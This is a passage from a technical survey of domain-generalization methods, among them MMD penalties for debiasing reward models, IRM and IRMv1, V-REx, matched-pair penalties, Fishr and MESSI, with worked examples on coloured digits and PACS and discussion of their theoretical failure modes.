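$$-\mathbb E\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function and P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m. This is marginal matching. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

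Their test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, closely resembles the coloured digits. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. All 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

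The theory explains this order. Veitch and colleagues' analysis calls for conditional matching when the label decides where the phrase goes, as it did here. The label proportions also differ, because 80% of responses with the phrase are chosen, but only 20% of those without it. A reward that cleanly separated good responses from bad would therefore incur the marginal penalty.

For length, Wang and colleagues report that a stronger penalty made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. Both versions also balanced quality and length better than subtracting a length-based term from the reward, though the paper shows this only in plots. The marginal penalty requires rewards to have the same distribution in every length bin, even if the longer answers in the data are more complete.

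Conditional matching was not the best method on every measure. In a test on film reviews, where the attribute was a topic such as music or acting, it reduced the bias most. But its accuracy on reviews without the topic averaged 61%, compared with 88% for the marginal penalty and 74% for the ordinary reward model. On restaurant reviews, both penalties reduced the bias and raised accuracy well above the ordinary model's. The marginal penalty also did better on a test of demographic discrimination.

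*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses gradient reversal instead. It splits the reward model's features into a causal factor, which predicts the human preference, and a non-causal factor, which is trained adversarially to remove any signal that predicts reward. The adversarial training cannot by itself separate length from quality, since both predict what judges prefer. To keep length out of the causal factor, the method therefore relies on its other constraint, which limits that factor to the information needed to predict preferences.

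## Constraining the classifier, matched pairs and gradients

CORAL, DANN and the other matching methods compare whole feature distributions. The methods in this section instead compare only the best classifier for each domain, the average loss, the features of paired examples, or the training gradients.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Write R_k(f∘g) for the *risk* in domain k, meaning the average loss there when the classifier f acts on the features from g. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, is the problem

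$$\min_{f,g}\;\sum_{k}R_k(f\circ g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\in\arg\min_{\bar f}R_k(\bar f\circ g)\;\text{ for every } k.$$

The constraint is predictor invariance, stated in terms of the classifier. In their regression example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. If the features include both X₁ and X₂, the best weight on X₂ is 0.91 in one source domain and 0.95 in the other, because the noise in Y differs. No single f is best in both domains, so the extractor has to drop X₂. With X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in every domain.

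Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every domain each time the extractor changes. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier instead. The extractor can absorb any rescaling, so the network's output Φ(x) becomes the prediction itself and the classifier just multiplies it by 1. If 1 is the best multiplier in domain k, then the slope of the risk with respect to the multiplier w is zero there. IRMv1 penalises the squared slope:

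$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_k\left[R_k(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_k(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

If shape, colour and label in the balanced coloured digits are each coded as −1 or 1, and the loss is ½(Φ − Y)², the slope is E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]. The best colour-only predictor on the pooled data outputs ±0.7. Its slope is −0.07 in the domain where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, so larger outputs would lower the loss there. In the domain where colour agrees 80% of the time, the slope is +0.07, so smaller outputs would lower the loss. The best shape-only predictor outputs ±0.5, and its slope is zero in both domains.

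Arjovsky and colleagues penalise the slope rather than the more obvious choice, the distance between f and each domain's own best classifier, because they found that this distance jumps at the solution they wanted. As the extractor shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best classifier's weight on X₂ grows to compensate, so the distance doesn't shrink smoothly. The slope penalty has no such jump. They estimate it without bias by multiplying the slopes from two separate batches, since squaring one noisy slope would overstate the penalty.

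On the coloured images, IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy on the source domains and 66.9% on the held-out domain, where ERM reached 17.1%. But Kamath and colleagues point out that the hyperparameters came from the run with the highest minimum accuracy across all three domains, including the held-out one.

### V-REx

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in the risks themselves. Their method, V-REx, adds the variance of the risks across the source domains. With the mean risk as the first term, the objective is

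$$\min_{f,g}\;\frac1K\sum_k R_k+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_K).$$

The coloured digits show how large λ must be. The table uses error rates as risks, although real training would use a smooth loss such as cross-entropy.

| Rule | Risk, domain 1 | Risk, domain 2 | Mean | Variance | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 10% |
| "High" only if shape and colour both point to high | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.000625 | 42.5% |
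| Follow shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 75% |

Colour scores 0.15 + 0.0025λ and shape scores 0.25, so shape has the lower, better score only when λ exceeds 40. At λ = 40 both score 0.25, but the middle rule, a compromise between them, scores 0.225 and stays ahead of shape until λ reaches 80. Krueger and colleagues add up the risks instead of averaging them, which doubles these thresholds when there are two domains.

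The thresholds depend heavily on how different the source domains are. If colour agreed with the label 86% of the time in one domain and 84% in the other, its mean risk would still be 0.15, but the variance would be only 0.0001. Shape would then beat colour only for λ above 1,000.

*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance with its square root, the standard deviation. Colour then scores 0.15 + 0.05λ, the middle rule 0.20 + 0.025λ and shape 0.25. All three tie at λ = 2. Colour has the lowest score below that value and shape has the lowest above it, so there is no range of λ in which the middle rule is best.

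The word "extrapolation" comes from a related objective that minimises the worst weighted combination of the risks, where the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. With non-negative weights, colour's worst case is 0.20, which is still lower than shape's. With a weight of 2 on the worse domain and −1 on the other, colour scores 2 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30, which is higher than shape's score. Colour would have a risk of 0.30 in a domain where it agreed with the label 70% of the time, which extends the trend from 90% to 80%. Krueger and colleagues found the variance version simpler and more stable.

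Unlike IRM, V-REx also responds to changes in the inputs that don't affect their relation to the label. Krueger and colleagues tested both methods on versions of the coloured digits with unequal mixes of classes, digits or shades, trying 340 hyperparameter settings at each level of imbalance. In the harder versions, V-REx beat guessing in 2% to 24% of trials, while IRM never did.

However, V-REx can't distinguish a badly fitted domain from a noisy one. If one hospital's labels contain more errors than another's, equalising the risks can require worse predictions at the hospital with more accurate labels. IRM does better in that case, and V-REx performed poorly on simulated regression tasks where the noise varied.

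On the original coloured digits, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy on the held-out domain with hyperparameters from the IRM experiment, which were chosen partly using that domain. When Krueger and colleagues selected models using only source data, average accuracy over the three domains was 52.1% for V-REx, 51.8% for IRM and 52.0% for ERM.

### Matched pairs and same-class pairs

Equal risks say nothing about how the network treats any particular input. MatchDG, which Mahajan and colleagues proposed along with the scanner example, compares examples that share an underlying object, such as the same patient scanned at two hospitals. It adds the distance between their features:

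$$\Omega=\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{matched}}\lVert g(x_i)-g(x_j)\rVert^2 .$$

In the scanner example, the offset makes two scans with the same stable quantity s differ by 1 in the raw reading x₁, but their values of x₁ − x₂ are equal. The pair penalty therefore selects x₁ − x₂, whereas conditional matching selected the raw reading.

Real datasets rarely contain such pairs, so MatchDG has to infer them:

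1. Pair each example with a random one of the same class from another domain.
2. Train features that bring the pairs together and push different classes apart.
3. Pair each example again, now with its nearest same-class neighbour in those features, and repeat.
4. Train the final classifier with the pair penalty.

The inferred pairs are only as good as the features used to find them. If the early features mainly encode colour, a red digit's nearest neighbour will be another red digit, and the penalty will not reduce the classifier's reliance on colour.

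SelfReg, published in 2021, skips the search and pairs random examples of the same class across the source domains. It pulls their features together without using any different-class pairs. A small extra network transforms the partner's features first, which helps stop all the features from collapsing to a constant.

Random pairs are easy to obtain but penalise different things. For the coloured digits, suppose the partners come from the two source domains:

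| Pair | Shape differs | Colour differs |
|---|---|---|
| Same underlying digit | 0% | 26% |
| Random digits with the same label | 37.5% | 26% |

With true matches, the penalty falls only on colour, but with random same-label pairs it falls more heavily on shape, because shape varies more within each class. Similarly, in the scanner example, the average squared difference between random same-class pairs is 0.67 for the raw reading and 1.67 for s, so the penalty favours the raw reading, which is the wrong feature. A same-class penalty makes classes compact, which may help for other reasons, but it doesn't particularly tend to keep stable features.

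### Contributions to the class score and gradient variances

Features are only half of a decision, since the classifier's weights determine how much each one counts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*, therefore penalise differences in the products of the two. If z_j is feature j and W_jc is its weight for class c, the class score is the sum of W_jc z_j over all features. The matrix R of all these products is the *rationale*, and the penalty is

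$$\Omega=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert R_i-\bar R_{y_i}\rVert^2,$$

where N is the batch size and R̄_y is a running average of the matrices for class y.

Suppose three features have weights 1, 1 and 0.01 for the correct class. One image has features (2, 1, 0) and another (1, 2, 10). The three possible penalties differ greatly:

| What the penalty compares | Squared difference |
|---|---|
| Features | 102 |
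| Class score (logit) | 0.01 |
| Contributions to the score | 2.01 |

The third feature dominates the feature penalty although it hardly affects the decision. The score penalty is almost zero, even though the first image relies mainly on feature 1 and the second on feature 2. Only the contributions reflect that difference without exaggerating the third feature. On PACS, Chen and colleagues found that penalising contributions improved on ERM more than penalising features or scores did.

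Once the running average has settled, the penalty is each feature's squared distance from its class mean, multiplied by the feature's squared weights. It doesn't use domain labels, so it also penalises features that are stable across domains but vary within a class. In the coloured digits, it would penalise shape more than colour if both had equal weights.

Fishr, from 2021, measures how much the gradient of the loss with respect to each classifier weight varies from example to example within each domain. It then penalises differences in this variance between domains. For the colour-only predictor above, the gradient variance is 0.36 in one source domain and 0.64 in the other. For the shape-only predictor it is 0.75 in both, so Fishr penalises the use of colour but not shape.

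### Hard constraints instead of a fixed penalty weight

The V-REx calculation shows that a fixed λ is hard to choose, because the right value depends on how much the spurious feature's accuracy varies, which the developer doesn't know. Constraining the risks to be exactly equal would remove the need to choose λ. Colour and the middle rule would both violate the constraint, however small the difference in risk between domains, so the classifier would use shape.

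Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, build a method on this idea. They assume that a transformation G turns an underlying image x into the image that domain e would produce, for instance by changing the stain. They then require

$$f(x)=f(G(x,e))\quad\text{for almost every } x \text{ and every domain } e,$$

where f is now the whole network. In practice, a generative model trained on the source domains stands in for G. This brings the method close to the exchange methods, but here the constraint applies to the prediction before and after the change.

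Exact equality is too strict for a trained network, so the practical constraint allows an average difference of up to a margin γ. Training alternates between two updates, an approach known as *primal-dual*:

1. Update the network to lower the classification loss plus λ times the difference between its predictions on original and transformed images.
2. Raise λ if the difference exceeds γ, and lower it towards zero otherwise.

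With a margin of 0.05, a measured difference of 0.12 and a step size of 10, λ rises by 0.7. The developer still has to choose γ, but γ specifies how much predictions may change, which makes it easier to interpret than a penalty weight.

An experiment by Kamath and colleagues shows why some slack is necessary. In three coloured-digit domains where shape agreed with the label 75% of the time, exact constraints on the slope yielded the shape rule. But when the experimenters changed the rates slightly, as sampling might, to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, the only solution left was a constant output of zero.

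Robey and colleagues prove that their relaxation approximates the constrained problem, and they report gains of up to 30 points over earlier methods. Their theory assumes that a change of domain alters how an input looks but not its relation to the label. The coloured digits break this assumption, but Robey and colleagues report that the method works well on them too. In practice, the method mainly requires a good generative model G. If G can't produce the change that occurs in the held-out domain, the constraint doesn't help the classifier handle that change.

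### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

Much of the theoretical criticism concerns IRM. One objection is that the slope penalty is much weaker than the constraint it replaces. Kamath and colleagues show this with another version of the two-bit problem, in which shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one source domain and 75% in the other. Exact IRM uses shape alone, but with the scalar multiplier and a very large λ, the best predictor also uses colour. The table compares this predictor's output, measured in the direction that shape indicates, with the best output for each domain.

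| Shape and colour | Output | Best in domain 1 | Best in domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Conflict | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

This predictor is not invariant, since an output of 0.294 means something different in each domain. Its penalty is still zero because the slope measures only whether scaling all the outputs up or down together would help. In each domain the outputs are too large when shape and colour agree and too small when they conflict, and the two errors cancel.

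When colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the held-out domain, the squared loss is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1, the scalar version. IRMv1 therefore relies on colour more than ERM does, and its reliance grows with λ. Adding source domains doesn't help as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

Trained networks didn't fail as badly. On coloured images with these rates, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 and ERM had about the same held-out loss, probably because training doesn't reach the exact optimum. In the original problem, where colour is the stronger signal, the scalar version finds the shape rule. The failure depends on the rates, which a developer working with real images wouldn't know.

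Exact IRM can also select a worse feature when several features are invariant. In another example from the same paper, two features each have a fixed relation to the label. Predictions from the first have a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and predictions from the second have a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between domains. If θ is negative in all the source domains, IRM selects the second feature, which does worse than the first in any domain where θ is positive.

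### How many domains IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask how many source domains are needed to rule out spurious features. In their model, some features have the same distribution given the label in every domain. The other d_e features have class averages that change from domain to domain. The network takes a linear mixture of both as input and is trained on unlimited data.

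They prove that linear IRM finds the right predictor if the number of source domains exceeds d_e. With d_e domains or fewer, it generally selects a predictor that uses spurious features, because such a predictor satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk.

For example, suppose there are two spurious features, both with variance 1. For positive examples, their averages are (2, 1) in one source domain and (1, 2) in the other, and for negative examples the signs are reversed. Neither feature alone has the same relation to the label in both domains, but their sum averages 3 for positives and −3 for negatives in both. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same in both domains, so the sum passes the IRM test. In a held-out domain where the averages for positives are (−2, −1), the sum's relation to the label is reversed. Adding a third source domain with averages of (1, 1) for positives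 would make the sum fail the test, since it would average 2 for positives there.

Each additional spurious feature adds another way to build such a combination, so the number of domains must grow with the number of spurious features. PACS provides three source domains, but photographs probably differ from drawings in far more than two ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a solution using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best stable predictor on the source domains.

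Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a similar sufficient condition for linear IRM and called it pessimistic, because two domains were often enough in their experiments. But those experiments had few kinds of spurious variation, and the coloured digits had only one.

### Held-out domains far from the sources

The result is worse for real networks, which are non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM penalty but fails on distant domains. They place a ball around each source domain's typical spurious features, large enough to contain almost all of that domain's examples. The extractor outputs only the stable features inside these balls and all features outside them, where the classifier behaves like one trained with ERM.

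On the source data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. The penalty comes only from the few examples outside the balls and shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. A held-out domain some distance from the sources falls almost entirely outside the balls, so the predictor makes the same decisions there as ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it misclassifies more than about 97% of examples. The argument extends to V-REx and similar objectives.

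The theorem shows that the objective allows this predictor, not that training would find it. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a network that ignores the spurious features near the source data and uses them everywhere else. But any argument that IRM works must then rely on something besides the objective, such as a tendency of networks to learn smooth functions.

Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, make smoothness an explicit requirement. They bound the error on a new domain, averaged equally over the classes, by

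$$\text{average source error}+\kappa+\alpha\,\varepsilon .$$

Here κ is the largest difference between the source domains' features within a class, and ε measures how far the new domain's inputs lie from the nearest source. The factor α measures how far apart the extractor can send two inputs. Invariance reduces only κ. Since nobody can control ε, Shui and colleagues reduce α by penalising how sharply the features change around blends of images from different source domains. The penalty improved several invariance methods in their tests, but too strong a penalty makes the features constant.

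### When a network fits its training data perfectly

A more practical objection applies even with plenty of domains. If a network predicts every training label correctly and with high confidence, its risk is close to zero in every source domain, whichever features it uses. The variance of the risks is therefore close to zero. The classifier is also nearly optimal in each domain, because risk cannot fall below zero, so the IRM penalty is close to zero too.

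Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) state this as a bound in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If the risks sum to at most δ, the squared slope in each domain is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. With the logistic loss, a correctly classified example with an output of 2 contributes a slope of about −0.24, and one with an output of 10 contributes about −0.0005. If every example were correctly classified with an output of 10, the penalty would be about 0.0000002, and even a λ of 10,000 would add only 0.002 to the objective. The network can thus lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without changing its features.

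In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that the problem isn't limited to particular penalties. They study linear classifiers on data with many more dimensions than training examples, where one direction is stable and another is spurious, with a strength that varies between domains. In some such settings, any method that separates the training data with a positive margin almost certainly has a worst-case error of at least 50%. A stable classifier that separates the data exists, but the data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from the others that do.

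Their simulations used 800 examples from one domain and 100 from another. With few dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx, CORAL and MMD all had better worst-case accuracy than ERM. As the dimensions increased, every method fitted the training data perfectly and the advantage disappeared.

Wald and colleagues propose training in two stages. The first trains a separate classifier for each domain on half of the data. The second uses the other half to learn weights for those classifiers' outputs, subject to an invariance constraint. The second stage has only two weights to learn, so it can't memorise its data and the constraint still has an effect. This method provably learns a nearly stable classifier in the same settings where perfect fitting fails.

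They also tested a variant on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, aiming to miss one type of bird equally often on land and on water. The usual penalty stopped working once the model fitted its training data, at around 1,000 dimensions. The two-stage method reduced the gap in miss rates by about 20% on average at every size.

PACS is probably close to the difficult regime. In the MixStyle tests, networks correctly classified about 99.5% of unseen images from the source domains, so there is little risk left for a penalty to compare. The coloured digits are different because some of their labels are flipped, so a network can reach zero loss only by memorising individual images.

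### Replies and repairs

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a solution to the exact IRM problem also minimises the worst-case risk over all domains. This supports the aim of IRM, but it doesn't fix the slope penalty used to approximate it or show that a network can find the exact solution.

Information-bottleneck IRM adds a penalty on how much information the features carry, often by penalising their variance. It addresses cases where stable features already determine the label, so spurious ones are redundant. A representation with both can satisfy the IRM constraint, but the extra penalty favours one that carries less information. This penalty alone does not distinguish stable features from spurious ones. In the coloured digits, colour and shape carry one bit each, so the invariance penalty is still needed to exclude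 colour.

Yoshida and Slavakis describe two more methods meant to reduce overfitting. Bayesian IRM replaces a single classifier with a distribution over classifiers and encourages that distribution to be the same across domains. The other method prunes the network to reduce its capacity to memorise.

Their own method adapts the idea behind V-REx to the IRM penalty. It squares the slope for each example before averaging, so positive and negative slopes no longer cancel, and then adds the variance of this average across domains. When labels are noisy, the new penalty isn't zero even for the right predictor. In the coloured digits with the squared loss, it is 0.19 for the best shape-only predictor, but the value is the same in both domains, so the variance term is zero.

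In their experiments on coloured digits, the original IRMv1 penalty fell almost to zero by the end of training, yet held-out accuracy was lower than with the new penalties, as the overfitting argument predicts. Yoshida and Slavakis report these held-out accuracies, in per cent, with a ResNet-18. VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets.

| | Coloured digits | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
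| ERM | 30.9 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| IRMv1 with the variance term | 68.1 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 |
| Bayesian IRM with the variance term | 69.0 | 76.5 | 56.6 |

The new term adds about three points on the coloured digits, but no method in the table beats ERM on PACS, and the differences on VLCS are small. The term also still depends on varied source domains. In a simulated regression task, as the two source domains became more alike, the error on the spurious weights rose from 0.21 to 0.69 for IRMv1 and from 0.13 to 0.56 for the best new penalty.

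Even a perfect implementation of IRM might have little to correct on PACS, so overfitting may not be the main reason for the result there. Krueger and colleagues point out that every predictor already satisfies the invariance IRM enforces when domains differ only in their inputs and the relation between input and label stays the same. PACS is probably such a case.

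## How much invariance helps before it harms

Constant features satisfy every invariance penalty, so any such penalty must reduce accuracy once it is strong enough. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the strength at which this happens and argue that global invariance does more harm as source domains are added. Their remedy, MESSI, concentrates the penalty on groups of domains instead of applying it equally to all.

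### Why more domains can leave less information

The argument uses *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Write I(Z;Y) for what the features reveal about the label. The extractor should maximise

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j} I\big(Z;D\mid Y,\,D\in\{i,j\}\big).$$

Each term in the sum measures how much information the features carry about which of two domains an example comes from, once the class is known. It is zero exactly when the features are conditionally invariant between those two domains. The number of pairs grows from 3 with three source domains to 136 with 17. Each new pair adds a penalty that is zero or positive, so the best achievable value of the objective cannot rise as domains are added. Under exact invariance, all the penalties are zero and the objective equals I(Z;Y), so the most label information the features can keep cannot rise either.

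This theorem limits information about the label on the source data, not held-out accuracy. In the balanced coloured digits, an extractor that keeps both shape and colour retains 0.49 bits about the label on the pooled source data. Requiring exact conditional invariance leaves only shape, which carries 0.19 bits, but raises held-out accuracy from 10% to 75%. Invariance also doesn't have to reduce the information, because features that identify the label perfectly in every source domain are conditionally invariant however many domains there are.

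Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the possible loss from invariance with four domains and two features, each −1 or 1. In domains 1 and 2, the first feature equals the label and the second is a coin flip. In domains 3 and 4, the features swap roles. They argue that a representation invariant across all four domains must suppress at least one of the features, whereas separate representations for the two pairs of domains can keep both.

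The example supports invariance within groups less strongly than it seems to. The sum of the two features has the same distribution within each class in all four domains, and a classifier that uses it is right 75% of the time. No classifier using only these two features can do better on average, because they don't reveal which group an image belongs to. If something else in the image, such as pencil lines, reveals the group, an extractor can use it to pick the right feature. Its output then equals the label in all four domains, which also satisfies the global constraint. The case for invariance within groups therefore depends on what networks learn in practice.

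### Turning up the penalty on PACS

Nguyen and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ on one PACS split. They also trained a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the source domain from the features within each class. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy on the probe's task and about 14% on classifying the seven object classes.

| λ | Distance between domains, within class | Probe accuracy (%) | Held-out accuracy (%) |
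|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.026 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 34.6 | 16.1 |

Domain predictability falls with each increase in λ in the table, but held-out accuracy peaks at λ = 0.01 and then collapses. At that peak, the probe still identifies the domain nine times out of ten. At λ = 10, the features contain almost no information about either the domain or the object. MixStyle showed the same pattern on PACS, where exchanges helped until they were extended to the last block.

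The collapse is beyond doubt, but the peak is less certain because it is a gain of 2.4 points at one setting on one split, with standard deviations of up to about a point. The best value in this sweep is also the weight that MESSI uses on all its benchmarks, and a developer without held-out labels could not have chosen it from this table.

### Adding domains on a fixed budget

A second experiment varied the number of source domains. Nguyen and colleagues rotated the coloured digits and changed how often colour agrees with the label, so that each combination of angle and colour rate forms a domain. The held-out domain has upright digits and uninformative colours. The total number of training images stayed fixed, so with 17 domains each one supplied less than a fifth as many images as with three. Held-out accuracy, in per cent, was:

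| Source domains | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weight 1 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 69.4 |
| CORAL, weight 100 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 66.5 |
| CORAL, weight 500 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 59.8 |
| MESSI | 50.8 | 57.1 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |

Extra domains helped at first. With three domains, every method was at chance, and the recurring accuracy of 50.8% suggests that the models gave every image the same label. By nine domains, MESSI had reached about 75%, the highest accuracy that a rule based on shape can reach.

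Accuracy then fell, and it fell further with a stronger penalty. From its peak to 17 domains, CORAL lost 2.6 points at weight 1, ending at 69.38%, and 7.9 points at weight 500, ending at 59.78%. The growing gap between the two weights is evidence that a strong penalty reduces accuracy more when there are more domains to align. The decline at weight 1 is harder to interpret, because MESSI also lost 1.9 points and the experiment has no ERM curve for comparison. CORAL also matches whole domains, whereas the theorem concerns matching within each class, so the test supports the general idea but does not isolate the theorem's mechanism.

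### Aligning domains that use the same expert

MESSI is a *mixture of experts*, a network with several parallel sub-networks and a router that decides how much each one contributes to the output. The router sees only the image, so the method needs no domain label at test time. One training step works as follows:

1. A pretrained vision transformer turns each image into a feature vector.
2. The router assigns the image a probability for each of six experts. The classifier receives the experts' outputs, averaged with these probabilities as weights.
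3. For each expert, class and source domain, the method averages the routing probabilities. Call this average ρ.
4. For each expert and class, it measures the optimal transport distance between the expert's outputs in domains i and j, and multiplies it by s(4ρ_i) × s(4ρ_j), where s is the logistic function.
5. It adds these weighted distances to the classification loss, together with terms that encourage confident routing, balanced use of the experts and differences between their outputs.

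Suppose one expert handles 90% of the dog sketches and dog cartoons but only 5% of the dog photos. The weight is 0.95 for aligning sketches with cartoons and 0.54 for aligning sketches with photos. Even two domains that an expert never handles get a weight of 0.25, so MESSI reduces the pressure to align them without removing it.

The paper's controls on PACS use the same architecture and change only the losses:

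| Classes and domains aligned | Routing and diversity losses | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 89.1 |
| None | all | 86.9 |
| All | all | 87.1 |
| Weighted by the router | diversity only | 89.0 |
| Weighted by the router | all | 90.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that global alignment reduces accuracy because aligning everything gives 87.1% and aligning nothing gives 89.1%. But the two settings also differ in their other losses. When those losses are the same, aligning everything gives 87.1% and aligning nothing gives 86.9%, so the two-point drop may have little to do with alignment. The results do support the router's selection, which beats aligning everything by 3.8 points under the same losses. That gain also depends on the routing losses, because weighted alignment without them is no better than no alignment.

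On PACS, the method takes 12.4 times as long per training step as ERM with a ResNet-50, and about six times as long as an earlier mixture of experts that uses the same transformer without alignment. Replacing optimal transport with MMD reduces the training time per step to 4.2 times ERM's but lowers PACS accuracy from 90.9% to 89.3%. The alignment adds no computation at test time.

In a test on wildlife photos from 243 camera locations, MESSI reached a macro-F1 of 33.2 at unseen locations, compared with 26.7 and 28.0 for two other mixtures of experts. The test didn't include a globally aligned version, so it doesn't show whether selective alignment caused the gain. Nguyen and colleagues expect MESSI to help less when there are few source domains, when some of them are missing classes, or when all domains already share strong stable features.

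### Where the held-out error comes from

These experiments show when accuracy falls but not which part of the network is at fault. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the held-out error into four components. They measure four errors in turn, and each component after the first is the increase from one error to the next. The table applies this to the balanced coloured digits, for an ERM model that keeps both shape and colour:

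| Error measured | Value | Component | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, source domains | 15% | underfitting | 15 |
| Best classifier for the held-out domain alone | 10% | inseparability | −5 |
| Best single classifier for all domains, tested on the held-out one | 25% | misalignment | 15 |
| Trained classifier, held-out domain | 90% | classifier non-invariance | 65 |

The features stay fixed, and the second and third rows need held-out labels, so this is a diagnostic, not a training method. Inseparability is large if the features have lost the information needed to classify the new domain. Here it is negative because reversed colour predicts the label well. Misalignment is large when each domain is easy to classify separately but no single rule works for all of them. Most of the error in this example comes from the last component, because training produced a rule that follows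 colour when one that follows shape would have worked on these features.

To measure invariance, Galstyan and colleagues train a domain classifier of the same type as the label classifier and subtract chance accuracy from its accuracy. They do this for the source domains, for source and held-out domains together, and within each class. The probe in MESSI's sweep tested only source domains, which is less than the guarantee proved by Galstyan and colleagues requires. They show that if features are conditionally invariant across both source and held-out domains, and source error is zero, then held-out error is also zero.

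On their version of the coloured digits, where each domain has its own random colours, nearly every method produced features that were invariant on the source domains but not on the held-out one. Total error was usually above 80%, mostly from misalignment and classifier non-invariance, while underfitting and inseparability were close to zero. The exception was a penalty on domain information based on the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion. At a weight near 1, it made the features invariant on the held-out domain as well, and error fell to 9%. Larger weights collapsed the features and raised the training error.

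On Camelyon17, inseparability was the largest component for the models that performed well. Invariance across source and held-out hospitals did not correlate with held-out error. Even ERM's features became more invariant after the first few epochs, and after that inseparability varied widely between runs. More invariance helped on the digits, where the domains were misaligned, but there was little reason to expect it to help on the tissue images, where the features were already losing information about the new hospital.

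Galstyan and colleagues then tried to avoid that loss by freezing the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and training only a linear classifier on top. Error at the test hospital was 7.7%, against 28.7% for a network trained from scratch with ERM. Turning off weight decay lowered the linear classifier's error to 7.0%, close to their estimated minimum of 6.2% for these features. IRM on the same frozen features had an error of 8.1%. The frozen network and the one trained from scratch differ in pretraining and architecture as well as in the amount of invariance, and Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear.

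### Invariance without smoothness

Features can also be perfectly invariant on the source domains and still fail after a small shift. Shui and colleagues give an example with a single input x:

| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Source domain 2 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 |

Suppose the extractor leaves the first domain unchanged, subtracts 2 from values between 3 and 4, and maps larger values to 5 − x. Positives from both domains then fall between 0 and 1, and negatives fall between 1 and 2. If the values are uniformly distributed and the classes are balanced, the features satisfy all three definitions of invariance, and a threshold at 1 classifies every example correctly.

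But the extractor has a jump at 4, sending 3.99 to 1.99 and 4.01 to 0.99. It also places 3, which is far from any positive in its own domain, on the threshold. If the held-out domain is the second source shifted down by 0.2, and the subtraction rule extends below 3, then a fifth of the negatives land below the threshold and a fifth of the positives land above it, so the error is 20%. Mapping the whole second domain to 5 − x is just as invariant on the source data and has no jump within that domain. It classifies all the shifted negatives correctly, which halves the error to 10%. Both extractors have an invariance penalty of zero, so the penalty can't be used to choose the second over the first.

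This is why the bound by Shui and colleagues in the previous section includes the factor α. α is the largest total variation distance between the feature distributions of any two inputs, and lies between 0 and 1. In an ordinary network without noise, α equals 1 if any two inputs have different features. The theory therefore assumes Gaussian noise in the features, so it describes real networks only loosely.

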